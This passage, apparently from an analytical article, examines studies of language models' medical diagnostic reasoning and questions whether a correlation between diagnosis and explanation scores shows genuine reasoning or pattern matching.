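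The models' rankings were also consistent with their assessments of the evidence. Whenever GPT-5.2 rated evidence as making a diagnosis more or less likely, it moved the diagnosis in that direction in its ranking, and most other models did so more than 97% of the time. But a consistent account can still be wrong. In one published case, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right diagnosis through steps that the physicians scored differently, and a benchmark that graded only the final answer would have given it full marks.

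Mehandru and colleagues think the large gain from the physicians' explanations may show that models have the medical knowledge but are poor at organising their beliefs. But the explanations also contain hints. One example describes a disease as "the least likely diagnosis", and the team acknowledge that such comments may simply direct the model's attention. Seven of the eight models also did better when given the evidence step by step than all at once. This suggests, only tentatively because the two tests used different instructions, that handling evidence in sequence isn't their main weakness.

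### Does a correlation of 0.85 rule out pattern matching?

Bassett and colleagues make the strongest claim for clinical reasoning. They had each model explain its diagnosis, and their jury of language models scored the diagnosis and the explanation separately. Across about 3,000 answers, the two scores correlated at 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. The team conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

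The result is evidence against the possibility that the models guessed diagnoses and attached generic explanations. If they had, the jury should have found many correct answers with bad reasons, and it found no extreme cases. The published examples also cite details of the particular patient, such as the viral load and antibody results behind a diagnosis of hepatitis B. However, the team says that a full answer to the question is beyond the scope of their study.

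But the diagnosis and reasoning scores would be correlated even if the explanations did not reflect how the models reached their answers. The jury gave a high reasoning score when a model's explanation matched the specialist panel's. If a model diagnoses a heart attack and the panel diagnosed pneumonia, the model will argue for a heart attack, and its explanation can hardly match. If both say pneumonia, the model will probably mention the cough, the fever and the X-ray, which are the standard reasons for that diagnosis. Both scores will therefore be higher on easy cases than on hard ones.

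The same jury also gave both scores, so its judgment of the diagnosis could easily have affected its judgment of the reasoning. The paper is inconsistent about what the jury was given. It defines the reasoning score as a match with the panel's reasoning, but also states that the three models on the jury had no access to that reasoning or to the patient's notes. If they had access to neither, they had little basis for scoring the reasoning except whether the diagnosis was correct, and they couldn't have detected an invented finding like the normal CK-MB in the dialysis case.

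The specialists read the records and scored one model's diagnosis and reasoning in each of the 300 cases. The correlation between the two scores would be better evidence because the specialists could check the explanation against the patient's results, but it would still compare an answer with an explanation written to justify it.

Researchers have to change the findings in a record to learn which ones a model relies on. In the invented record, they could lower the patient's creatinine from 2.1 to 0.9, her normal level, and change nothing else. If the model had interpreted the creatinine result, it would drop acute kidney injury from its answer and keep pneumonia. If it had instead associated kidney injury with dehydration and ibuprofen, it would probably still list the injury and might still give a good explanation.
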